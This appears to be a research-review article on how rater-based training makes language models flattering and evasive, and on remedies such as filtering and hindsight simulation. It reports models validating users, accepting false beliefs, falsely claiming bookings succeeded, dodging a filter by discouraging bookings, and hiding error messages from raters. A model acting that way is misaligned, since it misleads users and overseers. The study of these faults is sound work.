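The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model did each thing than people did when answering open-ended requests for advice. Each row comes from a separate version of the model that the researchers trained against that fault. The figures after training cover only requests the model hadn't trained on, so the comparison with the figures before training is approximate.

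| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | +59 | −12 |
| Avoids giving clear guidance | +73 | −4 |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | +30 | +32 |

The first two faults almost disappeared, and the model became somewhat less validating than people are. The third didn't improve at all. It probably matters most for someone with a false belief, since a model can be blunt and unsentimental and still accept a user's false claim that their relatives are spying on them.

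It is harder to clean up training data after users have rated it. Williams's team first mixed in standard examples of safe behaviour, but even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, they barely reduced the harmful encouragement in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's results on standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

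Next, the researchers had another language model remove conversations with harmful answers before each round of training, which generally helped more. In the booking experiment, this filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed this less obvious fault, which still earned good ratings.

Bhattacharjee's team suggest balancing preference data before training so that it includes enough cases where raters preferred a correction to undeserved agreement. They also recommend recruiting a wider range of raters. Both ideas follow from the differences between their three collections, but the team tested neither.

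### Showing raters more

A rater can only punish a mistake they know about. If the rater can't see everything the model did, the developer can try to account for what the rater probably missed. Lang's team tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of their software example. Ordinary training led to the wrong behaviour in all four. A method that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best behaviour in three, though the team attributed one of those results to luck.

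Using the method requires knowing what raters believe about things they can't see, which is easy to specify for a simulated rater but very hard for a person. Even knowing those beliefs perfectly may not be enough. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the model switched off error messages, no amount of feedback can reveal how much the rater would mind the messages being off.

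A more practical approach is to show raters a simulation of an answer's consequences before they judge it. *RLHS* (2025) describes this method, which it calls reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Suppose a shopper asks whether a television has a certain feature, and the model wrongly says it does. The shopper might rate that answer highly right away, but not after reading that the television arrived without the feature.

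This training produced advice that served people better than advice from models trained on immediate ratings, both in three simulated advising tasks and in experiments with human participants. People also remained highly satisfied, so the improvement didn't depend on making the model unpleasant. This result is the most encouraging among these remedies because the training corrects the rater's judgement instead of trying to remove the effects of mistaken ratings later.

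The method should work best when an answer has a clear and fairly quick consequence, as in the shopping example. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions that play out over many stages. A model that predicts good outcomes for bad advice would mislead the raters again, this time about the future.

But a simulation could show raters some consequences that real users would never learn about. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone after a quarrel with a friend, that person may stay satisfied for years because the friend never mentions it again. A rater who reads that the friend was still hurt and had stopped calling would have a reason to rate the reassurance lower.
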